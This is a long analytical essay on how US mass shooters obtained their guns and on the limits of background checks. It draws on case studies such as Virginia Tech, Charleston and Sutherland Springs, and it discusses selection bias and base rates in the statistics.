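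Some mass shooters buy a gun for the attack, and others use one they have had for years. CNA's *Weapon Acquisition and the Pathway to Violence* (2026) found an average of 54 days between purchase and attack in 16 mass shootings, with a range from four days in Uvalde in 2022 to 368 in Parkland in 2018. CNA chose those 16 because the shooter had bought a gun legally, so they can't be used to estimate how common legal buying is. The U.S. Secret Service could date at least one gun acquisition in 50 attacks, and in 19 of them the attacker had got the gun within the previous month. Schildkraut and colleagues report a much longer average of 430 days, which drops to about 335 without one gun that its owner had acquired 12,207 days (more than 33 years) earlier.

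The Mother Jones figures don't measure the same thing as the Violence Project's, because they are shares of guns or of shootings, not of shooters. Mother Jones' *A Guide to Mass Shootings in America* (2013) counted 143 guns in 62 shootings and found that the killers had obtained more than three quarters of them legally. Two years later, when the list had grown to 73 shootings, TIME's *Over 80% of Guns Used in Mass Shootings Were Obtained Legally* put the share of guns at 82 percent. Counting guns gives more weight to shooters who bring several, and a person who has collected eight rifles probably bought them in shops. KUNC counted shootings and found legally obtained guns in 85 of 114, or 74 percent, though its headline presents this as a share of shooters.

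The U.S. Secret Service found that the attacker had acquired at least one gun illegally in 29 of 126 gun attacks, or 23 percent. The remaining 77 percent matches the famous figure by coincidence, and not all of those attacks involved legally purchased guns. The agency established that the attacker had bought one of the guns himself in only 46 attacks. In many of the others, the gun belonged to someone else, or its origin is unclear from public sources.

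### How many passed a check or had a disqualifying record?

Until recently, people had to use the number of legal purchases to guess how many mass shooters had passed a background check. Schildkraut and colleagues recorded background checks separately from legal purchases. They traced 198 of the 305 guns that the shooters in their study brought to the scene.

| Source of the gun | Guns |
|---|---|
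| Licensed dealer | 118 |
| Access in the home | 29 |
| Theft | 18 |
| Private seller | 13 |
| Straw purchase | 9 |
| Home-made or 3D-printed | 6 |
| Gift | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

Dealers supplied about 60 percent of the guns with a known source, and all 118 of those sales involved a background check. Private sellers, the focus of the political argument about these checks, supplied fewer than 7 percent.

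Of the 175 shooters, 77 went through a background check. Ten of them passed even though they had a disqualification and should have been refused, so they did not buy their guns legally. The researchers identified no disqualification in the other 67, or 87 percent of those checked.

These numbers have a weakness that is visible only in the team's codebook, *Pre-Attack Communications and Behaviors of Mass Public Shooters (PACB-MPS) Database Codebook* (2026). For each gun, the number of shooters who bought from a dealer equals the number who passed a check: 75 for the main gun, 23 for the second, 12 for the third, and six for the fourth. This match suggests that the researchers inferred the check from the dealer sale and did not find separate evidence of it. That is reasonable, since dealers must run checks, but a buyer who gets his gun under the three-day rule hasn't passed a check. For about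 100 of the 175 main guns, the researchers don't know whether there was a check, so 77 is a minimum.

The same team found that 59 of the 175 shooters, or 34 percent, had at least one disqualification under federal law. The 59 include 24 juveniles, whom federal law restricts by age rather than through its list of prohibited persons. Leaving age aside, between 35 and 39 shooters, or about a fifth, had a disqualification. The most common of these were state felony convictions (12), drug use or addiction (nine) and domestic-violence protection orders (seven).

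The U.S. Secret Service found a somewhat higher share. Of the 133 attackers who used guns, 38 (29 percent) were barred from having one under at least one federal criterion. Twenty-seven had a felony conviction or indictment, and 14 had a domestic-violence conviction or a protective order against them. The agency identified no one who was barred for drug use, which rarely leaves a record that can be found in open sources. The other 71 percent had no *known* disqualification, but some of them were surely ineligible.

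The agency's annual reports were more alarming. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2018) found that at least ten of the 23 gun attackers of 2017 possessed their weapons illegally, two of them as minors. The agency's *Secret Service Releases Annual Report* (2020) put the share of illegally possessed firearms in 2019 at nearly half. The Washington Examiner's *Secret Service report finds many mass shootings involved illegally possessed guns* gave the count as ten of 24 gun attacks, or 42 percent. Illegal possession is a wider category than a federal disqualification, because it also covers minors and breaches of state law. The numbers are also small enough that two or three cases would change the percentage considerably. The agency's count of attacks in 2017 also changed, from 28 in its first report to 38 in the five-year study.

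A shooter can buy a gun legally and still possess it illegally on the day of the attack, if the disqualification came after the purchase. This is one reason the Secret Service's high figures and the Violence Project's 77 percent can both be correct.

A criminal record doesn't necessarily stop someone from buying a gun either, because arrests and most misdemeanours don't disqualify a buyer. In the Violence Project's data, 64.5 percent of the 172 shooters, or about 111, had a criminal record, and about 89 bought a gun legally. Those numbers add up to 200, so at least 28 shooters must have done both. Silver and colleagues found adult convictions for 19 of their 55 adult shooters, few of them for violent crimes.

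### How the definition changes the answer

All the figures so far concern attacks in public places, but most shootings that kill four or more people happen elsewhere. Everytown for Gun Safety counted 240 shootings with at least four people killed, in any location, between 2009 and 2020. Of these, 61 percent took place entirely in homes and 30 percent entirely in public. In at least 53 percent, the shooter shot a current or former partner or a relative.

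Everytown reports whether these shooters were allowed to have guns, but not how they got them. In 74 of the 240 shootings, at least one shooter was legally prohibited from possessing a firearm. Everytown argues that a stronger background check system might have prevented the 364 deaths in those shootings. That is possible for some of the deaths, but prohibited shooters may have stolen their guns, bought them before the prohibition, or passed a check by mistake.

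Missing data affects this figure as well as the 77 percent. Everytown knew the legal status of 192 of the 285 shooters. If 74 of them were prohibited, that is 39 percent of the shooters with a known status but 26 percent of all shooters. Everytown for Gun Safety (2019) excluded unknown cases, many involving shooters the police never identified, and put the share at one in three. Everytown's *1 in 4 mass shooters are legally prohibited from possessing firearms* (2023) gives the lower figure of one in four. Campaigners on either side can choose the base that suits them, and readers who see only the percentage will not notice.

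Domestic-violence convictions and restraining orders disqualify people from having guns, so prohibited shooters might be more common among men who kill their families, but Everytown's totals don't clearly show this. Everytown puts the share of prohibited shooters at 26 to 39 percent for all mass shootings, a range that includes the Secret Service's 29 percent for public attacks. Many violent husbands have never had a conviction or an order against them. The 77 percent figure should not be applied to family killings, because the Violence Project didn't set out to study them.

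Including gang shootings and street fights changes the count much more. The Gun Violence Archive, an independent research group, counts every incident in which four or more people are shot, whether or not anyone dies. By that rule there were 417 mass shootings in 2019 and 692 in 2021, according to The Marshall Project's *What You Need to Know About the Rise in U.S. Mass Shootings* (2022). The Violence Project counted at most nine in any year up to 2019. The Archive's incidents from 2017 to 2021 killed about one person each on average, so most of them were unlike a massacre in a supermarket.

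No one knows where most of those guns came from, partly because many of the shooters are never caught. But gang members presumably get theirs from friends and illegal sellers, as most offenders do. If 77 percent of the shooters in ten public massacres bought their guns legally, and 10 percent (an invented figure) did so in 400 other shootings, the legal share for all 410 would be about 12 percent. Someone who says that most mass shooters buy their guns legally and then cites a count of several hundred mass shootings a year is combining facts about different groups of shooters.

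### Adults and school shooters

The National Institute of Justice reports that more than 80 percent of people who attacked primary and secondary schools stole their guns from family members. These attackers make up only about 13 of the 172 shooters in the Violence Project's data, but they lower the overall share who bought at least one gun legally. If the gun source is known for all 13, roughly 85 percent of the other shooters with a known source bought at least one gun legally.

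A shooter who "stole" a gun was often a boy who took it from his parents' bedroom. Researchers classify this act differently. The Violence Project describes it as theft from family, Silver and colleagues have a category for guns that the shooter borrowed or took from someone he knew, and Schildkraut and colleagues separate access in the home from theft. The three studies' figures for "stolen" guns therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

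The shooters' ages explain the pattern better than their choice of a school as the target. A dealer can sell a rifle to an 18-year-old, but a 15-year-old has to get a gun from somebody else. The Violence Prevention Project lists four attacks on schools between November 2021 and September 2024, by shooters aged 14, 15, 18 and 28. CNA counts the 18-year-old, who attacked the school in Uvalde, among the shooters who bought their guns legally.

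When a shooter uses a parent's gun, the parent may have bought it legally and passed a background check, so the attack can count as a shooting with a legally bought gun even though the shooter could not have bought it. The background check doesn't cover what the parent does with the gun afterwards, and the National Institute of Justice notes that no federal law requires gun owners to store their guns safely.

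## Why did mass shooters pass the check?

Most mass shooters who pass a background check pass because they have no disqualifying record. Only ten of the 77 checked shooters in the dataset by Schildkraut and colleagues passed by mistake. Official inquiries have concentrated on such mistakes because investigators can trace them and victims' families can sue over them, so the best-documented cases are not typical.

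The table sorts eleven attacks by what went wrong, and asks whether complete records, available at once, would have led to a denial.

| Attack | How the shooter got a gun despite the check | Would complete records have led to a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech, 2007 | Nobody reported a disqualifying court order | Yes |
| Charleston, 2015 | The FBI did not find a police report in time | Yes |
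| Sutherland Springs, 2017 | The Air Force did not report a conviction | Yes |
| Odessa, 2019 | A dealer refused him, and an unlicensed seller did not | They did, at the dealer |
| Parkland, 2018 | He had no disqualification, despite warning signs | No |
| Buffalo, 2022 | He had no disqualification, despite warning signs | No |
| Lewiston, 2023 | He bought the rifle before the main warnings | No |
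| Manhattan, 2025 | He bought the rifle from his supervisor at work | Apparently not |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | He had no criminal record and gave no clear warning | No |
| Minneapolis, 2025 | The shooter had no criminal record | No |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | The guns belonged to his mother | No |

### Records that were missing or late

In April 2007 a student at Virginia Tech killed 32 people with two pistols he had bought through licensed dealers in February and March. Federal law barred him from buying either one. In December 2005 a special justice, a judicial officer who hears commitment cases, had found him a danger to himself and ordered outpatient treatment. Under federal regulations, such a finding disqualifies a buyer if it results from mental illness.

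The outpatient order never reached the database. Virginia law told court clerks to send the state police any order for "involuntary admission to a facility". The state's Virginia Tech Review Panel found that officials generally took this to mean only inpatient orders, although the state code's definition of "facility" included outpatient facilities. Nobody setting up the process seems to have noticed that the federal standard differed from the state's. The state police ran both checks and got "proceed" each time, and the buyer left each shop within minutes.

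He had also answered "no" to the form's question about whether he had ever been "adjudicated mentally defective" or committed to a mental institution. The panel could not tell whether he was lying. A student whom a court had sent to outpatient treatment might not realise that the form's wording applied to him.

Virginia was not unusually careless. That April, the FBI said that only 22 states had reported any mental health information to the federal database, and that Virginia had reported more disqualified people than any other state.

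Virginia's governor soon ordered state officials to treat outpatient orders as disqualifying and to collect them. The legislature wrote part of that policy into law in 2008, and in 2014 it told judges to pass the information to the court clerk as soon as practicable, according to Giffords' *Mental Health Reporting in Virginia*. Congress responded with the NICS Improvement Amendments Act, which became law in January 2008. The act offered states grants to improve their records and allowed the government to withhold a small part of other grants from states that fell far behind.

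The panel's chapter on guns recommended that the law say clearly that outpatient orders disqualify a buyer. If clerks had been sending those orders in 2005, both dealers would have received a denial. NRA-ILA (2007) accused the panel of using the chapter to promote an anti-gun agenda, and argued that none of its recommendations would have affected the attack. That is fair for the proposal to check private sales, because this buyer used dealers.

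Reporting did improve. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2012 that states had made about 1.2 million mental health records available by 2011, up from about 126,000 in 2004. Most of the increase came from a dozen states.

In Charleston, by contrast, the police had written the relevant report, and an FBI examiner spent parts of two days looking for it. *Sanders v US* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in a suit by survivors and victims' families, describes the events in detail.

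On Saturday, April 11, 2015, a man tried to buy a pistol from a dealer in West Columbia, South Carolina. The background check found an arrest six weeks earlier on a felony drug charge, so NICS returned a "delay". The arrest alone didn't disqualify him. To refuse him as an unlawful drug user, the examiner needed a test that confirmed the drug or an admission from him. She expected to find either in the police report.

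The arrest record contained two errors. It misstated the charge, which was misdemeanour possession of Suboxone, an opioid medicine, without a prescription. More importantly, it named the Lexington County Sheriff's Office as the arresting agency, but Columbia's city police made the arrest. Most of Columbia is in neighbouring Richland County, but the arrest took place in the part in Lexington County.

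On Monday the examiner faxed the sheriff's office and the county's prosecutors. The sheriff's office replied that afternoon that the Columbia police would have the report. The examiner checked her contact list for Lexington County, but the Columbia police were only on the Richland County list. She found the police department of West Columbia, a different city, and faxed it instead. It replied the next morning that it had not made the arrest. She turned to other cases while she waited for the prosecutors, who never answered. On Thursday the three business days ran out, and the dealer sold the gun. Two months later the buyer killed nine people at Mother Emanuel A.M.E. Church.

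The Columbia police report recorded that he had admitted possessing the Suboxone. Nobody in the lawsuit disputed that this admission would have been enough to deny the purchase.

The report was also in another FBI database, the National Data Exchange (N-DEx), which collects incident and arrest reports from police forces, but examiners could not search that database. In 2013 the FBI considered adding it to the check but decided against it, partly because searches returned too little and partly because of a conflict with rules on deleting records. The trial judge found that the examiner had broken no rule, since the procedures required only one fax to an agency and no follow-up. He blamed "abysmally poor policy choices" and dismissed the suit, but the appeals court revived it. The Trace (2018) reported that N-DEx held more than 400 million records and that the FBI planned to let examiners search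 it within about two years.

The political debate over Charleston centered on the deadline. Krouse describes a 2019 bill that would have extended it from three business days to several weeks. *Grassley Releases Statement after FBI Revealed New Information*, issued by Senator Chuck Grassley's office after the FBI disclosed the error, argued that a bureaucratic mistake had kept existing law from working and that the facts undercut the case for new gun laws. Existing law did bar the sale, but the deadline deserves some of the blame because it let the purchase go through before the search was finished. A longer deadline would have helped only if someone had kept searching, and this examiner had stopped by Tuesday.

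The disqualification was also rather weak, since it rested on one admission about one drug. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Hemani* rejected automatic disarmament of a regular marijuana user, so a buyer refused on similar grounds would now have a better argument for an appeal.

In November 2012 a court-martial convicted an airman of assaulting his wife and stepson. He could have received five and a half years in confinement, and a conviction that carries a possible sentence of more than one year bars a person from buying guns. Between December 2014 and October 2017 he bought four guns from licensed dealers. He denied on each form that he had such a conviction, and he passed every check. On November 5, 2017, he killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas.

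Air Force investigators should have sent the FBI his fingerprints as soon as they had probable cause, and the outcome of the case after his trial. They sent neither. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force's Failure to Submit* (2018) found that the agent in charge had nevertheless certified in the unit's computer system that the fingerprints had been sent, which allowed the agent to close the case.

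The unit had gone through five leaders in about four months, and four of its nine agents were probationary. Three investigators from the base's separate police squadron each gave the Inspector General a different and incorrect account of the fingerprint rules. The Navy prison where the airman served his sentence took prisoners' fingerprints but had a policy of not sending them to the FBI.

Such lapses were common. Over about two years, the same Air Force unit failed to send the FBI fingerprints for ten of the 49 people it had to report, and final case outcomes for 15 of the 49. The Inspector General had reported similar gaps across the armed forces in 1997 and again in February 2015, before the airman made three of his four gun purchases.

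The missing conviction was the only thing in his history that barred him from buying a gun, although other facts were alarming. He had twice entered a psychiatric hospital with severe depression and suicidal thoughts, but he went voluntarily, and only an involuntary commitment disqualifies a buyer. His commander had ordered him to stay away from his wife, but the federal ban requires a court order issued after a hearing. He left the Air Force with a bad-conduct discharge, which is one grade better than the dishonourable discharge that would have barred him.

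Survivors and relatives sued the government. In *Holcombe v. United States* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the buyer should not have cleared the check. The judge held the government 60 percent responsible for the harm, according to the Texas Tribune's *Federal judge finds U.S. government inaction mostly to blame for Sutherland Springs* (2021). The Texas Supreme Court ruled that a federal law shielding gun sellers, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, barred a similar suit against the shop that sold him the rifle, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting* (2022).

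The judge also found it more likely than not that proper reporting would have deterred the attack, according to CBN News' *Judge*. This is the strongest official finding that a working check would have prevented a particular massacre, but it is still a judgment about probabilities. A man refused by a Texas dealer could have looked for a seller who ran no check, as another Texan had already done.

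### Has reporting improved since 2017?

Congress passed the Fix NICS Act in March 2018, a few months after the Sutherland Springs shooting. Federal agencies were already supposed to send in disqualifying records. The Act requires each agency to report twice a year on the records it submits and to adopt a four-year plan for improvement. The Attorney General must publish a report on their compliance, and states and tribes that make similar plans get preference for grants, according to the Justice Department's *Attorney General William P. Barr Releases First Ever Semiannual Report*.

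Agencies have largely done the paperwork. The Justice Department received reports from 46 agencies in 2022 and 2023. GAO reviewed five agencies and found that all of them had plans to address their difficulties in submitting records, including by automating reports of arrests and case outcomes. The Air Force said it had reviewed all its case files since 1998 and updated the records that would stop someone buying a gun, according to CBS News.

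The Justice Department counted 120,998,642 records in the three national databases at the end of March 2022, nearly 20 percent more than in April 2018. One of the databases had grown by 45.3 percent. The databases would have grown without any new law, because courts and police create new records every day. To tell whether reporting has improved, one needs to know how many records agencies should have sent.

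The military figures do include that number. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Law Enforcement Organization Submissions of Criminal History Information* (2020) compares four reviews of the armed forces.

| Review | Fingerprints required | Share sent to the FBI | Share of final case outcomes sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 964 | 34 percent | 25 percent |
| 2015 | 1,102 | 72 percent | 70 percent |
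| 2017 | 2,502 | 76 percent | 69 percent |
| 2019 | 912 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The figure rose from 76 to 100 percent in two years, but the last review was narrower and covered only convictions that led to a dishonourable discharge or, for officers, a dismissal. The Sutherland Springs gunman had a bad-conduct discharge, so a case like his would not have been in the sample. Investigators are also least likely to forget the most serious cases. The Inspector General did find new procedures, training and supervision in most of the services, but the Navy's security forces had no oversight procedure for submitting fingerprints. Reporting has very probably improved, but the 100 percent figure doesn't show that the military now reports every conviction that bars someone from having a gun.

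Some of this work, such as adding tribal records, is recent. By the end of 2024, 149 tribes were using a federal programme that lets them enter records directly, and they had made 2,163 entries in NICS.

### Refused at the shop, then sold a rifle anyway

The man who attacked Midland and Odessa, Texas, in August 2019 had failed a background check five years earlier, when he tried to buy a gun at a sporting goods store. NICS found a record of a mental health adjudication, the kind of record that the reporting system had failed to supply for the Virginia Tech shooter.

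In October 2016 the Midland/Odessa shooter bought an AR-15-style rifle from a man who didn't run background checks on any of his buyers. Nearly three years later he used it to kill seven people and wound 25, according to the Justice Department's *Man Who Sold Midland/Odessa Shooter AR-15 Used in Massacre Pleads Guilty*.

Early reports, such as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Texas shooter got gun at private sale; denied in 2014 check*, described a private sale that had let the gunman evade the check. The seller was breaking the law, although people often cite the case as proof that the law allowed the sale. He advertised guns online, made about $100 to $200 profit on each completed weapon, and later admitted that he was "engaged in the business" of selling firearms. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that he should therefore have had a licence and run checks. Over four years he had also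 sold guns to three other prohibited people, apparently without knowing they were prohibited. The Justice Department announced in *Man Who Sold Midland/Odessa Shooter Ar-15 Used in Massacre Sentenced for Unlicensed* (2021) that he would serve two years in prison.

Gun-rights supporters can fairly point out that existing law already forbade the sale, though supporters of universal checks can reply that the law was easy to break. Texas requires no check for sales between private individuals, so a buyer had no reason to find the missing check suspicious, and an officer who saw the advertisement could not tell from it that the seller was breaking the law. If every sale required a check, a sale without one would be obviously illegal, but the rule would stop only sellers who obey it or fear being caught.

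The 2014 denial had some effect, since he did not buy the rifle until more than two years later. It is unclear whether he spent that time searching or gave up and then changed his mind. Better records would have made no difference, because the dealer's check had already worked and the second seller did not run one.

### Warnings that did not disqualify anyone

In February 2018 a 19-year-old killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida, with a rifle he had bought legally a year earlier. Mental health workers had assessed him in 2016 and decided that he did not meet the legal standard for holding him against his will. Almost six weeks before the attack, a woman who knew him told the FBI's tip line that he had guns and that she feared he would shoot up a school. Two days after the attack, the FBI admitted that its staff had never passed her warning to its Miami office.

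The Parkland shooter passed the check about eleven months before the call to the FBI's tip line. Even an earlier call would not have stopped the purchase, because a tip doesn't disqualify a buyer. So although the FBI also runs NICS, Parkland was not another failure of records. Because of the FBI's mistake, the police missed a chance to investigate him and possibly to intervene.

In June 2021 a 17-year-old in New York wrote at school that his plans after graduation were murder and suicide. State police took him to a hospital for an evaluation, and the hospital released him. He passed the background check when he later bought a rifle from a dealer, because an evaluation, unlike a commitment, doesn't disqualify a buyer. In May 2022 he killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. New York already had extreme risk protection orders, which can temporarily stop a dangerous person from buying a gun,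 but nobody had asked a court for one.

The Lewiston gunman, an Army reservist, bought his rifle in early July 2023. Later that month he entered a psychiatric hospital for about two weeks. In August he tried to collect a silencer from a dealer but was turned away after disclosing his mental health history on the form. He kept the guns he already had. In September a fellow reservist warned their superiors that he might carry out a mass shooting. Sheriff's deputies went to his home but never spoke to him, and on October 25 he killed 18 people. A state commission concluded that the sheriff's office had enough evidence to take him into protective custody and begin the process of removing his guns.

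Lewiston also shows a limit of any check that happens only at the time of sale. In early July the dealer had no reason to refuse him. By September several people thought he was dangerous, but he didn't need to buy anything more for the attack, and NICS doesn't recheck people who already own guns.

In July 2025 a man from Las Vegas killed four people in a Manhattan office building. Police said he had a documented history of mental health problems and had bought his rifle from his supervisor at work. He also held a Nevada permit to carry a concealed gun. His history did not disqualify him from buying a gun, and he did not buy the rifle in a shop, so a better database at the gun counter would probably have made no difference.

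All these histories look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Schools, hospitals and sheriffs deal with many people who say frightening things and never shoot anyone. People had raised concerns about the Parkland, Buffalo and Lewiston gunmen, but no official had turned those concerns into a legal decision that a background check could find.

### Little or nothing to find

The man who fired on a Las Vegas music festival in October 2017 was 64 and wealthy, and had no criminal record. His attack killed 60 people, including two who died of their injuries years later. Police found that he had bought more than 55 guns in the year before the attack, most of them rifles. The FBI's behavioural analysts later studied his life and found no single clear motive.

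Only the purchases might have attracted attention. Federal rules require dealers to tell ATF when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. A similar rule for certain semi-automatic rifles applies only in the four states that border Mexico, which don't include Nevada. But such a report would not have blocked a sale. Collectors also buy many guns, and federal law doesn't limit how many an eligible person may own.

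In August 2025 a 23-year-old shot through the windows of a Catholic church in Minneapolis during a school Mass and killed two children. Police said the shooter had no criminal record and had recently bought all three guns legally. Investigators later found violent writings in private notebooks, which could not have shown up in a background check.

### Someone else's guns

The Sandy Hook gunman did not need to pass a check because he used guns that his mother had bought legally. In December 2012 he killed her at home, then murdered 20 children and six adults at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut. Investigators found that the family had treated shooting as a shared hobby. His mother had written him a cheque to buy a pistol.

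She was an eligible buyer, and a perfect search of her records would have confirmed it. A check could have made a difference only if it had covered who else lived in the house and whether they could get at the guns. The federal form has no question about either. Most school shooters also get their guns from someone in their household, so the attacks that most increase demand for stricter checks are often ones in which the attacker never went through a check.

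### How much better records could do

Complete and searchable records would have stopped the dealer sales before Virginia Tech, Charleston and Sutherland Springs. Ten of the 175 shooters in the dataset from Schildkraut and colleagues passed a check despite a disqualification. This suggests that perfect records would have kept about 6 percent of the shooters from getting the guns they bought that way, if none had found another seller.

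The true figure could be higher, because researchers can miss a disqualification just as an FBI examiner can. It could also be lower, because some of the ten might have bought from a private seller without a check, as the Odessa gunman did, or might already have had another gun.

Even a small share of these attacks can kill many people. The three best-known record failures preceded 67 deaths. Better records also help eligible buyers, because incomplete records cause some mistaken denials. This may be why the NRA and gun-control groups both supported the Fix NICS Act, though they agree on little else about background checks.

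Officials clearly could have acted on a specific warning in only three of the other eight attacks, those in Parkland, Buffalo and Lewiston. In each case, they would have needed to seek a new legal decision about the man. In Las Vegas and Minneapolis, officials had no comparable warning to take to a court.

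## Does a record of legal purchases show that background checks fail?

Figures on how mass shooters got their guns can't show that background checks fail, because they cover only the attacks that went ahead. If being denied a gun stops someone from carrying out a massacre, he never enters a database of mass shooters. The figures better support the narrower claim that perfect checks, under the current list of disqualifications, would stop only a small share of the attacks that still happen.

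### From "bought legally" to "checks don't work"

The fullest version of the argument is in *Why Background Checks Do Not Stymie Mass Shooters*, which the libertarian magazine Reason published days after the 2022 Buffalo attack. It cites National Institute of Justice figures showing that 77 percent of shooters bought guns legally and 13 percent illegally, and concludes that checks would have been "no obstacle" in 87 percent of cases. The Heritage Foundation's *Stop the Bumper-Sticker "Solutions" to Mass Shootings* likewise argues that evading the existing checks is not the problem with mass public shooters. James Alan Fox, a criminologist who has studied these attacks for decades, accepts the premise, saying in Northeastern University's *US mass shooters exploited gaps, errors in background checks* that most of the shooters got their guns legally because nothing in their backgrounds disqualified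 them.

Most adults who attack in public did buy their guns legally, but the 87 percent figure is imprecise. It comes from subtracting the share of illegal purchases from 100 percent, so it includes teenagers who took a gun from home and never faced a check. It also leaves out shooters whose guns researchers couldn't trace.

Reason uses the figure to argue against requiring checks on private sales, and it is some evidence for that argument, because a man who passes a check at a gun shop would also pass one at a gun show. The figure is much weaker evidence about the checks that dealers already run, and it is no evidence about ordinary gun crime, which involves different people and different sources of guns. In a Washington Post fact check that the Sun Journal reprinted in 2022, Fox estimated that new laws might prevent only about one mass shooting a year, but he favoured them because they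 might reduce gun violence in general.

### The attacks that never happened

A record of legal purchases doesn't show that background checks fail, because the checks may have prevented some shootings that would otherwise be in the record. Similarly, the fact that nearly everyone inside a bar with a strict doorman is old enough to drink doesn't show that the doorman is useless. Statisticians call this problem selection bias, which means that the cases available for study aren't a fair sample.

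Suppose that 100 people would carry out a mass shooting if they could get a gun. Sixty have no disqualifying record and buy their guns legally. Of the 40 who do have a disqualifying record, background checks stop 30, and ten get guns some other way. That leaves 70 attacks. In a study of them, 86 percent of the attackers would have bought their guns legally, even though the checks prevented 30 of the 100 attacks that would otherwise have happened.

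The same 86 percent could result whether background checks prevent no attacks or most of them. Each row of this table starts with 100 would-be attackers, and all the numbers are invented.

| No disqualification | Disqualification | Stopped by checks | Attacks that happen | Share by legal buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 14 | 0 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 75 | 25 | 13 | 87 | 86 percent |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 86 percent |
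| 30 | 70 | 65 | 35 | 86 percent |

We can't tell which row is closest to the truth without knowing how many disqualified people would attack if they could get a gun, and nobody has counted them. The data don't show that checks work either, because the row in which checks prevent nothing fits as well as the others. The share of attackers who bought their guns legally also rises as checks get better. If the checks in the original example stopped all 40 disqualified people, every remaining attacker would be a legal buyer, and someone judging the checks by that share would wrongly conclude that they had failed.

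A few people who failed background checks while planning shootings are known because the police arrested them. *New Braunfels Man who Planned Mass Murder Attacks Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Texas, describes a young man who had been planning mass shootings since November 2022. In January 2024 he tried to buy a shotgun at a pawn shop and failed the check because of his age and the type of gun. He failed again on May 31, and the FBI got a warrant for his arrest five days later. He is in no dataset of mass shooters because he never attacked anyone. The check doesn't deserve all the credit, since the FBI also thanked members of the public for reporting what they had seen. Agents found an altered rifle and 60 rounds in his home, so he was armed despite the refusals.

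An informant told the FBI that an Austin man was planning a mass shooting. The background check system had blocked him several times over the years, according to Fox News' *FBI arrests Austin man said to be planning mass shooting*. In 2002 he bought a pistol but had to return it when the check result came through.

A refusal can also keep an attacker out of the shooting data without preventing the attack. The man accused of firebombing marchers in Boulder, Colorado, in June 2025, injuring 15 people, had tried to buy a handgun the previous November. He failed the check because he was in the country without legal status, according to CPR News' *CBI notified Homeland Security after attempted gun purchase by Boulder attacker* (2025). The refusal may have helped, since a handgun might have made the attack deadlier, but it would look like a complete success in a count of shootings alone. The Secret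 Service avoids this error because it counts attacks with any weapon.

Three cases can't show how often refusals prevent attacks. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compared failed plotters with successful ones and found that the failed plotters were significantly younger. It suggests that younger children may find it harder to get a gun. They may also be worse at keeping secrets. Most research on mass shooters has no such comparison. *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators*, a 2026 study, lists the lack of a comparison group among its limitations.

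### The limit on a check of past disqualifications

Negative vetting, which looks only for past disqualifications, can't stop someone who has none, however complete its records are. In the original example, a perfect check would stop the 40 disqualified people and none of the other 60, so it could prevent at most 40 percent of the attacks.

Data on completed attacks don't reveal that ceiling, because the checks may already have stopped many disqualified people. They do show how much a better check could still prevent. In the example, disqualified people commit ten of the 70 remaining attacks, so a perfect check would prevent at most 14 percent of those attacks. The real figure may well be lower, since only about 6 percent of the shooters in the dataset by Schildkraut and colleagues had passed a check that should have stopped them.

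Newspapers have tried to count the attacks that wider checks might have affected. The Los Angeles Times' *How many mass shootings might have been prevented by stronger gun laws?* compared 167 shootings since 1966 with five proposed laws, and estimated that requiring checks by unlicensed sellers might have affected 16. That count is probably too high, because the newspaper's example is Charleston, where the seller was a licensed dealer. A New York Times analysis, excerpted in The Violence Project's *The Mass Shootings Where Stricter Gun Laws Might Have Made a Difference* (2022), found at least four attackers since 1999 who would have faced a check under a proposal then before Congress. Both counts cover only attacks that happened, so they can estimate what new checks might add but not what existing checks achieve.

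A Connecticut study found a similar limit for ordinary violent crime. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015) describes the study, which covered 23,292 adults who had been in hospital with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. Researchers compared violent crime before and after 2007, when the state began sending its mental health records to NICS. The risk of violent crime fell by 53 percent among people with a mental health disqualification and no disqualifying criminal record, compared with 34 percent among voluntary patients, who could still buy guns. The researchers credited the new reporting with preventing about 14 violent crimes a year.

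But only about 7 percent of the people in the analysis had a mental health disqualification, so the total number of crimes fell only from an expected 612 to 598. The article calls this a reduction of less than half of one percent, although its own counts give about 2 percent. The researchers found no reduction among people with disqualifying criminal records, presumably because they didn't need a licensed dealer to get a gun.

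In *Simulating the bounds of plausibility*, the size of the barred group also matters. Barring everyone in a group defined by psychiatric hospitalisation or alcohol-related convictions, 0.23 percent of New York City's adults, reduced simulated gun homicide by less than 5 percent. Effectively barring about an eighth of a group ten times larger, people with various other convictions, was enough to reduce it by 5 percent.

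Background checks could stop more dangerous buyers if lawmakers expanded the list of disqualifying records. *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime* identifies eight kinds of earlier offence that predicted violence among people who legally bought handguns in California, and suggests wider bans. But more than a third of the shooters in the Violence Project's data had no known criminal record, so even a ban on everyone with a record would miss them. Swanson and colleagues note that a records search also can't identify a person in a first episode of psychosis who has never seen a doctor or a judge. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* finds that some features of the purchase and the gun give some indication of risk among buyers with no record, but a criminal record is a much stronger indicator.

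### Trying to predict who is dangerous

A broader check could try to predict which buyers will commit a massacre, whether or not they have a disqualification. This is difficult because almost no buyers will. *Comparing different models to forecast the number of mass shootings* (Lei and MacKenzie, 2023) reports that the United States has had fewer than ten mass shootings in any single year.

Suppose that ten of 10 million gun buyers are future attackers, and that a test flags 99 percent of future attackers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. The test will probably flag all ten attackers. It will also flag 1 percent of the harmless buyers, which is about 100,000 people, or 10,000 for each attacker.

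This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common future attackers are in the group tested. Suppose a share *p* of buyers are future attackers, and the test flags a share *s* of them and clears a share *c* of everyone else. The chance that a flagged buyer is a future attacker is then *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). The table applies the same 99 percent test to different groups.

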